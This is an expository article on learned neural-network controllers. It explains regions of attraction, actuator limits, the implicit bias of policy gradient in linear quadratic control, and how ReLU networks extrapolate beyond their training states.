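# Learned Controllers Outside Their Training Region: Why They Fail, How the Limit Is Found, and What Design Changes

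## Controllers, states and the region a controller is trained on

A controller is a rule that turns the current condition of a machine into a command for it. Cruise control, for example, sets a car's throttle according to its speed. For most of the field's history, engineers derived such rules from equations of motion. In a learned controller, the rule is a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters an algorithm adjusts until it performs well in the situations encountered in training. Engineers now use learned controllers for walking robots, drones and cars driven at the limit of tyre grip.

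Suppose a network has learned to balance a pole from any tilt up to ten degrees. At thirty degrees it still produces an output, because a function has a value at every input, but that output was never tested in training. Sometimes the network still brings the pole upright. Explaining when it does requires a few terms from control theory and machine learning.

### State, action and feedback

The state $x$ of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) requires the state to determine the system's future evolution once the inputs are known. The state of a mass sliding on a rail therefore consists of its position and velocity. Position alone is not enough, because two masses at the same spot with different speeds end up in different places.

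The action $u$ is whatever the controller sets, here the force on the mass. The dynamics $\dot x = f(x,u)$ specify how the state and action determine $\dot x$, the state's rate of change over time. A controller, called a policy in machine learning, is a function $u = \pi(x)$. Substituting it into the dynamics gives the closed loop, $\dot x = f(x,\pi(x))$, which has no free input. Success, failure and stability are properties of the closed loop, not of the neural network alone.

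Feedback lets a controller correct for gusts, bumps and errors in the engineer's model. More important here, it also means that the controller's outputs affect its later inputs, because each action changes the next state. A program that mislabels one photograph does not make the next one any less familiar, but a controller that steers badly for half a second may well face a less familiar situation as a result.

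To train anything, an engineer also needs a number to improve. Control theory uses a cost and reinforcement learning a reward, which is the same thing with the sign reversed. A standard cost appears in Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*:

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H} x_h^\top Q x_h + u_h^\top R u_h .$$

The first term penalizes distance from the target, which is at zero, and the second penalizes control effort. The matrices $Q$ and $R$ set the weights of these penalties. The training loss is the average of this sum over runs from a finite set of starting states, so a state that none of these runs reaches contributes nothing to it.

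### Two ways to train

In reinforcement learning, the controller improves by trial and error. At each time step, the policy reads the state and selects an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). A run of these steps is an episode, after which the environment typically resets. Over many episodes, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the total reward. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, contrasts this with classical optimal control, which designs the feedback law from a mathematical model and an objective.

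Imitation learning starts from an expert, either a person or a slower program that already does the task. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the expert's states as inputs and the expert's actions as correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the objective as

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{expert}} \big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\exp}(s) \,\|\, \pi(s)\big) \big],$$

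where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between the expert's choice of action and the learner's. The important part is the subscript. The average runs over the states that the expert visits, and once the learner is in charge the states are its own. A small error on the first set is compatible with a large error on the second. *Physical AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion, that low imitation error does not guarantee success in closed loop, but it does not treat this as a verdict on imitation. Human demonstrations have solved tasks that competing reinforcement-learning methods could not, and the survey would have engineers look first at what the data cover.

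Reinforcement learning trains a controller on the states that its successive versions reached through trial and error, while behaviour cloning trains it on the states that an expert passed through. A very skilled expert may get into trouble so rarely that the data contain hardly any examples of recovery.

### Starting states and visited states

The training region is the bounded set of states that occurred in training, whether or not an episode began there. Experimenters usually describe training by its starting states, such as "at rest, within one metre of the target", but the training region is wider. A mass that starts at rest must move to reach the target, so nearly every state along its path has a velocity that no starting state had. A state is out-of-distribution if it lies outside the training region or occurred so rarely in training that it had almost no influence on the result. Extrapolation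 is the trained controller's behaviour at out-of-distribution states, whether good or bad.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a state "on-policy" if the finished policy, from its usual starts, reaches it with probability above a small threshold, so states it reaches only very rarely do not count. The remaining states are "off-policy" if some other policy could reach them and "unreachable" if none could. An off-policy state may still belong to the training region, because an earlier version of the controller could have visited it. An evaluator who has the simulator but not the training logs cannot tell whether this happened.

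Some methods deliberately enlarge the training region. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) start with a small box of states, periodically simulate the current controller, and stretch the box to include the farthest states that its successful trajectories reach. However, a state inside the training region is not necessarily safe. For a cart balancing a pole, the starting states from which they found the finished controller to succeed filled less than 1% of the final training box.

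### One system, two controllers

A system with a single number for its state is enough to pull these ideas apart. Let the target be $x = 0$ and let

$$\dot x = x + u, \qquad |u| \le 2 .$$

Without control, $x$ grows exponentially, much as a pole falls faster the further it leans. The action can oppose this growth with a strength of at most 2. The starting states used in training lie anywhere in $[-1,1]$.

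Two controllers come out of training. Both use $u = -2x$ on $[-1,1]$, and they part company beyond it:

- The *holding* controller keeps $u = -2$ for every $x$ above 1.
- The *releasing* controller uses $u = 2x - 4$ above 1. It eases off as $x$ grows, reaches zero at $x = 2$ and then pushes the wrong way, up to the limit of $+2$.

For negative $x$ each is the mirror image.

Inside $[-1,1]$ both closed loops are $\dot x = -x$, with solution $x(t) = x_0 e^{-t}$. The state decays to zero without leaving the interval, so here the training region and the range of starting states are the same set. This is peculiar to one dimension. As Tedrake (2009) points out in MIT course notes, a first-order system on a line either approaches a rest point steadily or diverges steadily, and cannot oscillate.

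Now take effort as the cost, $\int u^2\,dt$, and require that $x$ end at zero. Each controller pays $\int 4x_0^2 e^{-2t}\,dt = 2x_0^2$. Nothing can pay less. Since $u = \dot x - x$,

$$u^2 = (\dot x + x)^2 - 4x\dot x ,$$

and the last term integrates to $2x_0^2$ along any path from $x_0$ to zero, while the square is never negative. Both controllers are exactly optimal on everything that training measured. Averaged over evenly spread starts, the cost is $2/3$ for each, and another million episodes from the same starts would not separate them. (Training of this kind is underdetermined: many controllers tie for the best score.)

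For $x > 1$, the holding controller gives $\dot x = x - 2$, which is negative when $x < 2$. The releasing controller gives $\dot x = 3x - 4$, which is negative only when $x < 4/3$.

| Start | Holding controller | Releasing controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | decays to 0 | decays to 0, same path |
| 1.2 | back at 1 after 0.22 time units | back at 1 after 0.31 |
| 1.5 | back at 1 after 0.69 | passes 2 after 0.46, never returns |
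| 2.1 | runs away | runs away |

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which a given controller brings the system to its target. In the notation of Li and colleagues, it contains each $x_0$ whose trajectory $\phi(t,x_0)$ tends to the target as $t \to \infty$. The region is $|x| < 2$ for the holding controller and $|x| < 4/3$ for the releasing controller. Algebra is enough to find these two regions, but for a neural network in many dimensions, proofs usually require a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every trajectory.

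Both regions are larger than the training region. Even the releasing controller recovers from starts up to a third beyond anything in training, because at $x = 1$ the state is already moving inward at speed 1, and a continuous controller needs some distance to reverse that. If the controller's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of $x$ (a Lipschitz constant of $L$), then beyond the edge $\dot x \le -1 + (1+L)(x-1)$, and recovery is certain up to $x = 1 + 1/(1+L)$, which is $4/3$ for $L = 2$. The releasing controller therefore has the smallest recovery region possible for a controller of that steepness that behaves perfectly in training. A steeper controller could fail closer to the edge, and one that jumped at $x = 1$ could fail immediately beyond it.

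### Where learning stops mattering

No permitted controller can bring the system back from $x \ge 2$, because $\dot x = x + u \ge x - 2 \ge 0$ for any permitted action. Full braking holds the state still at $x = 2$, but above 2 the state keeps increasing despite it. By symmetry, the recoverable set, meaning the states from which at least one permitted controller could bring the system back, is $|x| < 2$. The holding controller recovers the system from every state in this set.

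There are therefore two kinds of failure, with different remedies. From a start at 1.5, the releasing controller fails because of what it did or didn't learn, and better training or a better network could fix that with the same motor. From a start at 2.1, every controller fails, and only a stronger actuator helps. Raising the limit on $u$ from 2 to 3 would move the boundary to 3. The table also shows the first kind of failure turning into the second. From 1.5, the releasing controller takes 0.46 time units to carry the state past 2. Until then, a fallback controller, which is a simpler and trusted rule, could still take over and save the run. An engineer who looked only at the end of the log would find a state that no controller could recover, and might blame the motor.

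The boundary at 2 is a case of a general formula. Aoustin and Formal'skii (2010), in *Ball on a Beam*, consider a linear system with one unstable component $y$, obeying $\dot y = \lambda y + d\,u$ with $|u| \le u_0$. It is recoverable exactly when

$$|y| < \frac{|d|\,u_0}{\lambda},$$

and any linear feedback strong enough to stabilise it, clipped at the actuator's limit, recovers from that whole set. Clipping of this sort is saturation: past the limit, larger demands change nothing. With $\lambda = d = 1$ and $u_0 = 2$ the formula gives 2, and the holding controller is their feedback law. They apply it to a ball rolling on a motor-driven beam. With a 0.2 kg ball and a 19-volt limit, and everything initially at rest with the beam level, the ball can start up to 6.8 cm from the centre. At that distance the ball's weight exerts as much torque as the motor can produce at standstill. In their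 simulations of the full nonlinear equations the controller recovered the ball from anything nearer and lost it from that distance outward. That no other controller could do better on the nonlinear system is their belief, not a theorem. The match between one controller's region and the recoverable set is also partly luck of the problem. On a circular beam, which has two unstable components, the clipped feedback law they propose can come as close to the recoverable set as one likes without filling it.

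All of this also applies to controllers designed without learning. Stein (2003) states as a basic fact that no bounded control can stabilise an unstable system from every state. He simulated the X-29, an experimental aircraft too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided for long, with a controller that engineers had designed from equations and a limit on how fast the control surfaces could move. Small commands gave ordinary responses, but once commands were large enough to reach the limit, a slight further increase made the aircraft diverge. *Power System Supplementary Damping Controllers in the Presence of Saturation* (2017) notes that a linear feedback law that stabilises a linear system does so from every state if the actuator has no limit, and that the region becomes bounded only with saturation. It then compares that region with the set of states from which recovery is possible. So a learned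 controller's failure far from its training states is not by itself evidence that learning was at fault, because recovery from the starting state may have been impossible for any controller.

Safety research often requires only that a system avoid failure, not that it reach a target. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) defines the viability kernel as the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure for all time, and stresses that a state can lie outside the kernel without having failed yet. If failure in the example means reaching $|x| = 10$, the viability kernel is $|x| \le 2$. The kernel includes the endpoints, where full braking can hold the state still but cannot return it to the target. A system at $x = 3$ has not failed yet, but no controller can keep it from failing. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) use the kernel to evaluate a machine before its controller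 is designed. In a simple spring-legged model of running, a fixed landing angle gives stable running only for a narrow range of angles and states. If a controller can choose the angle at every step, the model can keep running from many states outside the fixed-angle basins of attraction.

### Ways out of the training region

A system can start outside the region its controller was trained on. For example, someone may switch on a robot in a posture that training never used. *Analyzing Generalization in Policy Networks* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023) does this deliberately, testing networks on states larger than those in training.

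A disturbance can also push the state out of the training region. Suppose the state is at 0.9 and a sudden shove moves it to 1.4. The holding controller brings it back, but the releasing controller does not. After the shove, the system behaves as if it had started at 1.4, so the region of attraction determines both which starting states and which shoves a controller can recover from. Testing controllers from states outside their training range therefore also tests how they handle shoves. Stein advises engineers to check that the worst expected upset cannot drive the closed loop out of the region of attraction. A steady push is harder to withstand than a sudden shove. In the example, a constant push stronger than 1 overpowers both controllers from any start in $[-1,1]$, because without the push their net inward speed at the edge is only 1.

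Finally, the controller's own errors can carry the system out of the training region without any outside event. *Physical AI* gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which leads to observations that were not in the demonstrations. In the one-dimensional example, an error in $u$ would have to exceed 1 at the edge before the state could drift out. Many real tasks have a much smaller margin for error, and small errors can accumulate over a long run.

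### New states and changed dynamics

In all these cases the dynamics are the same as in training, but they can change too. A car on a wet road may have the same position, speed and heading as on a dry one but respond differently to the same steering. Witty and colleagues class a change in the dynamics (in their terms, a modified transition function) as a problem of transfer, not of extrapolation to new states.

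A change in the dynamics can make a controller fail even from states it was trained on. If the example's $\dot x = x + u$ becomes $\dot x = a x + u$ with $a = 1.5$, both regions of attraction shrink, to $|x| < 4/3$ for the holding controller and $|x| < 8/7$ for the releasing controller. With $a = 2.5$, the closed loop inside $[-1,1]$ becomes $\dot x = 0.5x$, and both controllers fail from every start except zero, including all the other states they handled in training. No test of distant states under the old dynamics would have revealed this. A controller with stronger feedback could still recover from $|x| < 0.8$. Tedrake's *Underactuated Robotics* (2024) gives a milder example, $\dot x = -x + \alpha x^3$. Its region of attraction is $|x| < 1$ when $\alpha = 1$, but if $\alpha$ may lie anywhere between $3/4$ and $3/2$, only the states with $|x| < \sqrt{2/3}$, about 0.82, are in the region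 for every possible $\alpha$.

Experiments often change the dynamics and the starting state at once. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) reports tests of a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees. The controller supplies a schedule of commands and the conditions for switching between them. It had succeeded in 90.11% of trials on dry asphalt from one initial condition, as in its development, but completed the turn in 18.7% of 1,152 simulated trials under other conditions. Rain changed the dynamics by lowering the road's friction, and a wait of between 0.5 and 6.5 seconds before the manoeuvre changed the starting state by altering how far the car had settled. The trials also moved the controller's switching thresholds away from the values intended in training, so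 the overall drop does not measure extrapolation to new states. Finding how much of the drop is due to friction or the starting state would require a breakdown by condition.

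## Mathematical results on what training leaves undetermined

The holding and releasing controllers tied for the best possible training score, so the score alone could not determine which one training would produce. A real training run still ends at one controller, which depends on the algorithm's starting parameters and the rule it uses to change them. Machine-learning theorists call this tendency to reach some equally good solutions rather than others an implicit bias. Razin and colleagues worked out how it affects a controller's behavior from unseen starting states, in a setting simple enough for exact answers. They studied policy gradient, a family of reinforcement-learning methods that repeatedly adjust a controller's parameters in small steps along the gradient of the training score.

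### A cost with infinitely many minimisers

The setting is a version of the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the textbook problem of steering a linear system to zero at the least quadratic cost. Time runs in steps, the state $x_h$ is a list of $D$ numbers, and

$$x_h = A x_{h-1} + B u_{h-1}, \qquad u_h = K x_h .$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the system moves on its own, $B$ describes how actions affect it, and $K$ is the controller, which is the only part that training adjusts. Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x_h = (A+BK)^h x_0$.

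Three assumptions make ties possible. Actions cost nothing, so $R = 0$ in the cost given earlier. The controller has as many independent actions as the state has numbers, which makes $B$ invertible. And the set $S$ of training starts does not span the state space, so at least one direction is perpendicular to all of them. With $Q$ set to the identity, the training cost is

$$J(K;S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x_0\in S}\sum_{h=0}^{H} \big\|(A+BK)^h x_0\big\|^2 .$$

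The $h=0$ term is the squared size of the starting state, which no controller can change. The later terms are all zero exactly when the controller brings the state to zero in one step, that is, when $Kx_0 = -B^{-1}Ax_0$ for every $x_0$ in $S$. Because $K$ is linear, this condition also determines its output at every linear combination of the training starts. It does not constrain $K$ in directions perpendicular to all of them, so infinitely many controllers reach the same minimum.

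Linearity changes what it means to be outside the training region. Doubling the starting state doubles every later state and action, so a controller that handles a start of size 1 also handles a start of size 1,000 in the same direction. With no limit on the actions, every state is recoverable too. What training leaves open here is a matter of direction, not distance. (Neural networks do not scale in this way, and their behaviour far out depends on their form.)

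Razin and colleagues measure extrapolation on a set $U$ of perpendicular unit vectors that together fill out the directions missing from $S$. Their optimality measure is the average squared size of the state one step after an unseen start,

$$\mathcal E_{\rm opt}(K) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x_0\in U}\big\|(A+BK)x_0\big\|^2 ,$$

and their cost measure is the excess cost over the whole run, $\mathcal E_{\rm cost}(K) = J(K;U) - J^*(U)$, where $J^*(U)$ is the lowest cost any controller can reach from $U$. Among the controllers that are perfect in training, exactly one brings both measures to zero. As a baseline they take the controller that is perfect on $S$ and outputs zero on $U$. Dividing by the baseline's value gives a normalised error, which is 1 for no extrapolation and 0 for perfect extrapolation.

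### Two systems in the plane

Let $D = 2$, $e_1 = (1,0)$ and $e_2 = (0,1)$, and let $B$ be the identity. Training starts with $K = 0$ and runs from $e_1$ alone.

Suppose first that $A$ is also the identity, so that an uncontrolled state stays where it is. The run from $e_1$ never leaves the line through $e_1$, and the only entry of $K$ that affects the cost is the one that maps $e_1$ to $e_1$. Training moves that entry to $-1$ and leaves the rest at zero. The learned controller brings the state from $e_1$ to zero in one step, but it outputs zero at $e_2$, so a state that starts there stays there for the whole run. The optimality measure is 1, the cost measure is $H$, and the normalised error is 1 in both cases.

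Now let $A$ swap the two vectors, so that $Ae_1 = e_2$ and $Ae_2 = e_1$. The first training run, with the controller still at zero, alternates between $e_1$ and $e_2$, starting at $e_1$. The gradient at each visited state is weighted by the number of later steps that the action there can affect. For $H = 2$, the visit to $e_1$ has weight 2 and the visit to $e_2$ has weight 1. A gradient step just long enough to correct the action at $e_1$ therefore makes only half the needed correction at $e_2$, and the new controller has $Ke_1 = -e_2$ and $Ke_2 = -\tfrac12 e_1$. The training cost is now at its minimum, so learning stops. Starting from $e_2$, the state halves in size on the first step and reaches zero on the second, so the normalised error is $(1/2)^2 = 0.25$.

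For any even horizon, the same sum gives $Ke_2 = -\frac{H}{H+2}\,e_1$ and a normalised error of

$$\frac{4}{(H+2)^2},$$

which is 0.25 for $H=2$ and 0.01 for $H=18$. The longer the run, the more nearly equal the weights of the two states become. Both systems have the same training start and the same number of perfect controllers. They differ only in whether the system carried the state into the missing direction while the controller was still bad.

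Reaching the minimum in a single jump requires the theorem's step size, here $2/(H^2+2H)$, and smaller steps give worse extrapolation. For $H=2$, let the closed loop send $e_1$ to $c\,e_2$ and $e_2$ to $b\,e_1$. The cost is $1 + c^2 + b^2c^2$, training starts at $b=c=1$, and very small gradient steps preserve the relation $\ln b + b^2/2 = c^2/2$. When $c$ has fallen to zero, $b^2$ is 0.57, more than twice the 0.25 left by the single jump. Longer horizons also help less than the formula suggests, because with very small steps the error levels off near 0.40 as $H$ grows. The system itself produces some extrapolation, but the perfect extrapolation in the theorem for infinitely long runs depends partly on the step size.

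### Why unvisited directions stay untouched

The identity system is one case of a general result. For any of these problems, the gradient of the cost is a sum of terms, each ending in $x_h^\top$ for some state $x_h$ that the current controller visited. If $x$ is perpendicular to every visited state, then $x_h^\top x = 0$ in each term, and no update can change the output at $x$. Since $K$ starts at zero, $Kx$ stays at zero throughout training. Razin and colleagues prove this for any square $B$, any $Q$ that assigns no negative costs, and any step size. By the same algebra, a controller with a different starting value would keep that value in the unvisited directions, so its behaviour there depends only on its initialisation.

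How much harm this does depends on the system. When $A$ is the identity, a neglected state fails to improve but does not get worse. If $A$ instead multiplies the second component by 1.5 at each step, the controller trained from $e_1$ still scores perfectly and still outputs zero at $e_2$, so the second component grows more than fiftyfold in ten steps.

The positive result also extends to more dimensions. Let $A$ shift each of $D$ basis vectors to the next in a cycle, train from $e_1$, and let $H$ be a multiple of $D$. Policy gradient with step size $1/(H^2/D + H)$ then reaches a perfect training score in one update, and both normalised errors are at most

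$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}.$$

For $D=H=5$ the bound is 0.64, but the explicit formula for the learned controller gives a better value of 0.30 for the optimality measure, because the error is uneven. The fraction of the state that survives one step from $e_d$ is $2(d-1)/(H+D)$, so the controller does worst in directions that the first run reached late, when few steps remained to be affected. This unevenness disappears if only the first coordinate carries a cost. The system then incurs that cost once per cycle, every action in the cycle gets equal credit, and extrapolation, measured by the same cost, is perfect at a finite horizon.

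These results conflict with a familiar rule from supervised learning. When a linear regression has many perfect fits, gradient descent from zero finds the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. Policy gradient need not find the smallest $K$ that is perfect in training. Razin and colleagues prove that this smallest $K$ is always the baseline, which outputs zero in every unseen direction. In the swap system with $H = 18$, the baseline's squared norm is 1, while the learned controller's is 1.81, and the excess makes it extrapolate. Unlike in regression, where the inputs are fixed, the controller's own runs supply further inputs during training. Policy gradient may minimise some other measure of complexity, but Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

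### Random systems

The identity and the cyclic shift are hand-picked extremes. For a more typical case, Razin and colleagues draw every entry of $A$ independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt D$. With probability one, the first $D$ states of an uncontrolled run from any nonzero start then span the whole space, so a long enough run misses no direction completely. They prove that for $H > 1$ and a small enough step size $\eta$, a single policy-gradient update already gives

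$$\frac{\mathbb E_A[\mathcal E_{\rm opt}(K^{(2)})]}{\mathbb E_A[\mathcal E_{\rm opt}(K_{\text{baseline}})]} \;\le\; 1 - \eta\,\frac{H(H-1)}{D},$$

where $K^{(2)}$ is the controller after that update.

The theorem requires $\eta$ to be at most $1/\big(4DH(H-1)(4H-1)!!\big)$, where $(4H-1)!!$ is the product of the odd numbers up to $4H-1$. Under this limit, the largest guaranteed improvement is one part in 10,500 for $D=5$ and $H=2$, and about one part in 65 billion for $D=H=5$. A second version holds with high probability and not just on average, but 90% confidence with $H=2$ and one training start requires a state of at least 12,601 numbers. Both versions cover only the first update and only the optimality measure. They prove that some extrapolation occurs in random systems, but they cannot be used to predict how much.

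The amount of extrapolation has to be measured by experiment. Razin and colleagues trained linear controllers with $D=H=5$ for 100,000 small steps, 20 times for each kind of system. Controllers trained on the identity system did not extrapolate. Those trained on the shift and random systems extrapolated substantially but imperfectly, usually less for the random systems. Extending the horizon to 8 helped, but training became unstable at much longer horizons. Drawing $B$ and $Q$ at random as well as $A$ improved extrapolation markedly, which their theory does not explain.

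### A pendulum and a quadcopter

The same authors trained neural networks on two simulated machines to test whether the pattern holds beyond linear systems. One is a pendulum that a motor must bring upright. The network was trained from two starting positions, both at rest, about 29 degrees to either side of upright. Its initial outputs are close to zero, so early in training the pendulum falls and swings through the lower angles. After training, the authors released the pendulum at rest from five positions: hanging straight down, and 45 and 90 degrees to either side of that. All five runs ended within about 0.04 radians (2.3 degrees) of upright. The motor's torque was not limited, so it was possible to bring the pendulum upright from all five positions.

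Other networks were deliberately trained to fail, using the ordinary cost plus a term that rewarded the wrong target from the five test starts. The reported network brought the system upright from both training starts just as accurately and left it hanging in all five tests. A network of the same size can therefore fit the training states and fail elsewhere, though ordinary training did not produce one. The reported normalised error is close to zero, but its baseline is the deliberately failing network, so a controller could score well without being very good.

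The second machine is a 27-gram quadcopter that must hover at one metre. In training it started at heights from 0.75 to 1.25 metres, sometimes 25 centimetres to one side, and each run lasted one second. Razin and colleagues describe extrapolation to lower starts as near-perfect, but the final states they list are more mixed. Of five runs from unseen starts at half a metre, three ended within 4 centimetres of the target height and a fourth ended 12 centimetres low. The fifth ended back at half a metre, tilted by 0.71 radians and falling at 3.2 metres per second.

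A separate run added five starts at a quarter of a metre. After one second none had settled, and all were descending at between 1.4 and 3.1 metres per second. The learned controller still did far better than the sabotaged one, which had put the quadcopter near the ground, and the paper notes that extrapolation decays with distance. A one-second run also cannot show whether a quadcopter close to its target will stay there.

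One more quadcopter test fits the theory less well. The training starts were at the target and half a metre to each side, and the unseen starts lay between 0 and 1.25 metres along one horizontal axis. An uncontrolled quadcopter drops straight down and never drifts to those unseen positions, so early training should not have explored them. Yet all five runs ended within about 20 centimetres of the target, though several were steeply tilted and still moving. In a neural network, a change made for one state alters the output at others, so training can affect states the quadcopter never visited. The paper concludes that nonlinear systems need a better measure of exploration than a list of visited places. For now, the claim that extrapolation depends on exploration is proved for linear controllers but is only a plausible hypothesis for neural ones.

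### Assumptions that practice breaks

The theory and all these experiments compute the gradient exactly by differentiating through known equations of motion. Much of reinforcement learning has no such equations and estimates the gradient from trials with randomised actions. The randomness would push the state into new directions, so the exact zero found for the identity system would no longer hold. Razin and colleagues leave estimated gradients to future work.

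The assumption that actions are free matters more, because practical costs nearly always penalise effort. Razin and colleagues show that such a penalty can remove the ties altogether for the cyclic shift with $B = Q = R = I$ and an infinite horizon. The best controller then cancels only 62% of the state at each step, because the penalty outweighs the benefit of cancelling it all. The remaining 38% moves on to $e_2$, then $e_3$, and eventually through every direction, so the optimum depends on the action in each. Only one controller is therefore optimal from $e_1$, and it is optimal from every other state too. If the identity system replaces the shift, the leftover state stays on the line through $e_1$ and infinitely many controllers still tie. An effort penalty thus determines the controller's behaviour only in directions that the system reaches by itself or under control.

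Full actuation is also rare. The quadcopter has four motors and twelve state variables, so it cannot cancel an arbitrary state in one step. The negative result holds for a $B$ of any rank, so it still applies, but the guarantee for the shift system does not apply.

### Stability lost while the cost falls

*Boundary Collisions and Weak Excitation in LQR Policy-Gradient Flows* (Liu, 2026) removes two of these assumptions. The objective now penalises actions, and one actuator is enough, but the starting states used in training still miss some directions. Time is continuous, and training begins with a controller that stabilises the system from every starting state. Liu asks whether following the exact gradient keeps the system stable.

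If the starting states used in training cover every direction, a falling cost keeps the controller away from the edge of stability. Near that edge, some pattern of motion, called a mode, decays more and more slowly, and its accumulated cost grows without limit. If the starting states miss some directions, this protection can fail. The slow mode contributes a cost proportional to $a^2/y$, where $y$ is its decay rate and $a$ measures how strongly the starting states excite it. If $a$ shrinks in proportion to $y$, the contribution goes to zero even as the controller loses stability.

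Liu's planar example is

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + 5\sqrt3\,x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = \sqrt{14}\,x_2 + u,$$

with every training start on the $x_1$ axis. The feedback $u = -\sqrt{14}\,x_2$ stops $x_2$ from growing but never brings it back to zero. From any start on the $x_1$ axis this flaw is invisible, because $x_2$ stays at zero and $x_1$ decays normally. Liu proves that exact gradient descent from a whole range of stabilising controllers reaches this one in a finite training time, with the cost falling all the way. Similar systems exist in every dimension from two upwards, and the behaviour survives small changes to their numbers, so it is not a coincidence of fine tuning. How often it occurs in systems that nobody built for the purpose is unknown.

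Visiting every direction during training is not enough for extrapolation, because the strength of the visits also matters. In Liu's example, the training runs enter every direction up to the moment of collision, because feedback from $x_1$ pushes $x_2$ slightly, but the visits become weaker as the controller approaches the edge.

Adding even very small starts in the missing directions restores the guarantee that training stays stable and converges to the optimal controller. If their variance is $\varepsilon$, the smallest decay rate during training is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, proportional to the typical size of the added starts. In a three-dimensional example it was 0.023 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and 0.00022 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$. This supports the proposal Razin and colleagues make at the end of their paper, that engineers should choose training starts for what they reveal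 about other states. But if the added starts are very small, the controller passes close to instability on its way to the optimum, and training in finite steps could make it unstable.

### Undetermined objectives and undetermined models

*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) addresses a related question for a learner that copies an expert. The expert plans several steps ahead, applies the first action and then plans again. The learner knows the dynamics, sees the states and actions, and tries to infer the expert's cost function. Several cost functions may reproduce everything observed, but they all predict the same action at every state in the affine hull of the observed states, which is the smallest point, line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that contains them. In a two-dimensional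 system, three observed states that do not lie on one line therefore determine the expert's action at every state, even if the cost function remains ambiguous. For states outside the hull, the paper only bounds the error.

Prior knowledge can extend the range over which the observer can predict the expert's action. If only the linear terms of the cost are unknown, one exact observation is enough to predict the action everywhere. This result assumes that the expert solves a linear quadratic problem, which a human demonstrator presumably doesn't.

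Engineers who first estimate the dynamics and then design a controller face the same ambiguity in the model. Under fixed feedback $u = Kx$, the next state depends on $A$ and $B$ only through $A+BK$. For example, a system with $A=1$, $B=1$ and another with $A=2$, $B=3$ both halve the state at every step when $K=-0.5$, so no amount of data gathered under that feedback can distinguish them. Yet cancelling the state in one step requires $K=-1$ in the first system and $K=-2/3$ in the second. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) gives a case in which data gathered under a nearly optimal controller do not reveal the parameters an engineer needs to improve it, and adding a probing signal to the actions solves the problem. But the ambiguity is sometimes harmless. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) shows that when some actions carry no cost, a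 learner that treats its current model estimate as correct can accumulate very little excess cost over time, even if the data never fully identify the dynamics.

All these proofs concern linear controllers. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe, 2026) takes a first step towards networks, using one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged) to control a system whose state is a single number. Without constant offsets, such a network amounts to two linear controllers, one for positive states and one for negative. The paper gives conditions on the step size and initial weights under which, with high probability, training keeps the system stable throughout and converges to the best controller. The result does not address unseen starts, but the two-piece form shows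 how a controller could fail on them. If every training run starts positive and stays positive, the units that act on negative states receive no gradient, so that half of the controller keeps its initial weights.

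## How the form of a network decides what it does far from its training states

A linear controller scales its action in proportion to the state, but a neural network does not. Its behaviour at very large states depends heavily on its activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies to a weighted sum of its inputs. Training changes the weights but not the curve, so for the common activation functions, mathematicians can describe how a whole network behaves at very large states before it is trained.

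### ReLU networks end in straight lines

At any state, each ReLU unit is either off (output zero) or on. States with the same on-off pattern form a convex region, and inside a region the network is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. There are finitely many regions, and a ray that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it. Every ray from the origin therefore eventually enters a region it never leaves, as *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves. From that point on, the output changes at a constant rate along the ray.

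In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how far out the last straight piece begins, which the argument leaves open. They trained ReLU networks of various depths and widths on curved functions, then fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation, so the predictions stopped curving almost as soon as the data ended. They also prove that, for a two-layer network in an idealised limit (infinite width and infinitesimal training steps), the slope along a ray approaches its final value with an error proportional to one over the distance.

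A ReLU network can therefore be right far from its data only where the correct function is nearly straight along rays. In the same experiments, networks trained on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions failed outside the training range. Networks trained on linear functions succeeded if the data covered every direction from the origin, and did much worse if one coordinate was constant or had only one sign. The linear controllers of Razin and colleagues also depended on which directions training had covered, but a linear controller that is correct at a state is also correct at the opposite state. A ReLU network needs data from both because it may use different units for each. In $d$ dimensions, Xu and colleagues prove that $2d$ examples, consisting of $d$ perpendicular states and their negatives, are enough for exact recovery of a linear function.

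Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference* that if a function has corners, the training data must also include all of them. A ReLU network trained on both sides of zero can learn $|x|$ and continue it correctly at any distance from the training data, but one trained on only three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth has no information about the other forty-seven.

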